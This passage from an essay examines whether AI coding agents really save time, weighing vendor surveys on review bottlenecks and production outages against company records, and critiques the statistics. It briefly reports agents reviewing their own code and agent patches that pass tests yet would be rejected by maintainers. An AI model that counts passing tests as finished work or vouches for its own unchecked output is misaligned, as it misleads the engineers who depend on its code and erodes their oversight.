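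Surveys have found that code review is a constraint. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, paid for by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In the survey, 45 percent called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another question found that 47 percent worked in organisations that, by their account, relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written.

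Faster review doesn't necessarily save time either. When METR asked maintainers to judge patches that had passed their tests, the maintainers would have rejected about half. A team that speeds up review by approving more patches without close reading will therefore also accept more patches that maintainers would reject.

### Outages

The calculation should also include the hours spent repairing faults in AI-written code that reach live systems. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey by Undo, which sells debugging tools, of 300 engineering leaders at large American and British companies. In the previous six months, 81 percent had seen an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools. Release cycles were no faster than before AI at 79 percent of the companies, and the leaders estimated that their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8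 hours producing code.

The 81 percent figure has no comparison with incidents that people caused. If AI tools contributed to half of a company's changes, and those changes were exactly as risky as the others, a company with three incidents in six months would still have an 87.5 percent chance (1 − 0.5³) that at least one involved AI. The survey also covers only companies with complex, critical software, where every outage is serious and changes have always been slow.

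*Vibe Coding* cites another vendor's survey, which has the same weakness. Of more than two hundred technology leaders, 81 percent reported more problems in live systems because of AI-generated code, although 92 percent were confident that such code was ready for use.

The company records are more reassuring. After firms adopted agents, the number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, and the estimated change was slightly negative. Woodruff had written days earlier that teams using AI break more of what they ship, but he withdrew that claim for the typical firm. He notes that companies that pay to analyse their engineering are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug report counts are a poor guide to outages, which the study did not measure.

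One of the 21 engineers whom Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated commits. That engineer's company now requires a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code, which may prevent further outages but gives senior engineers more code to review.
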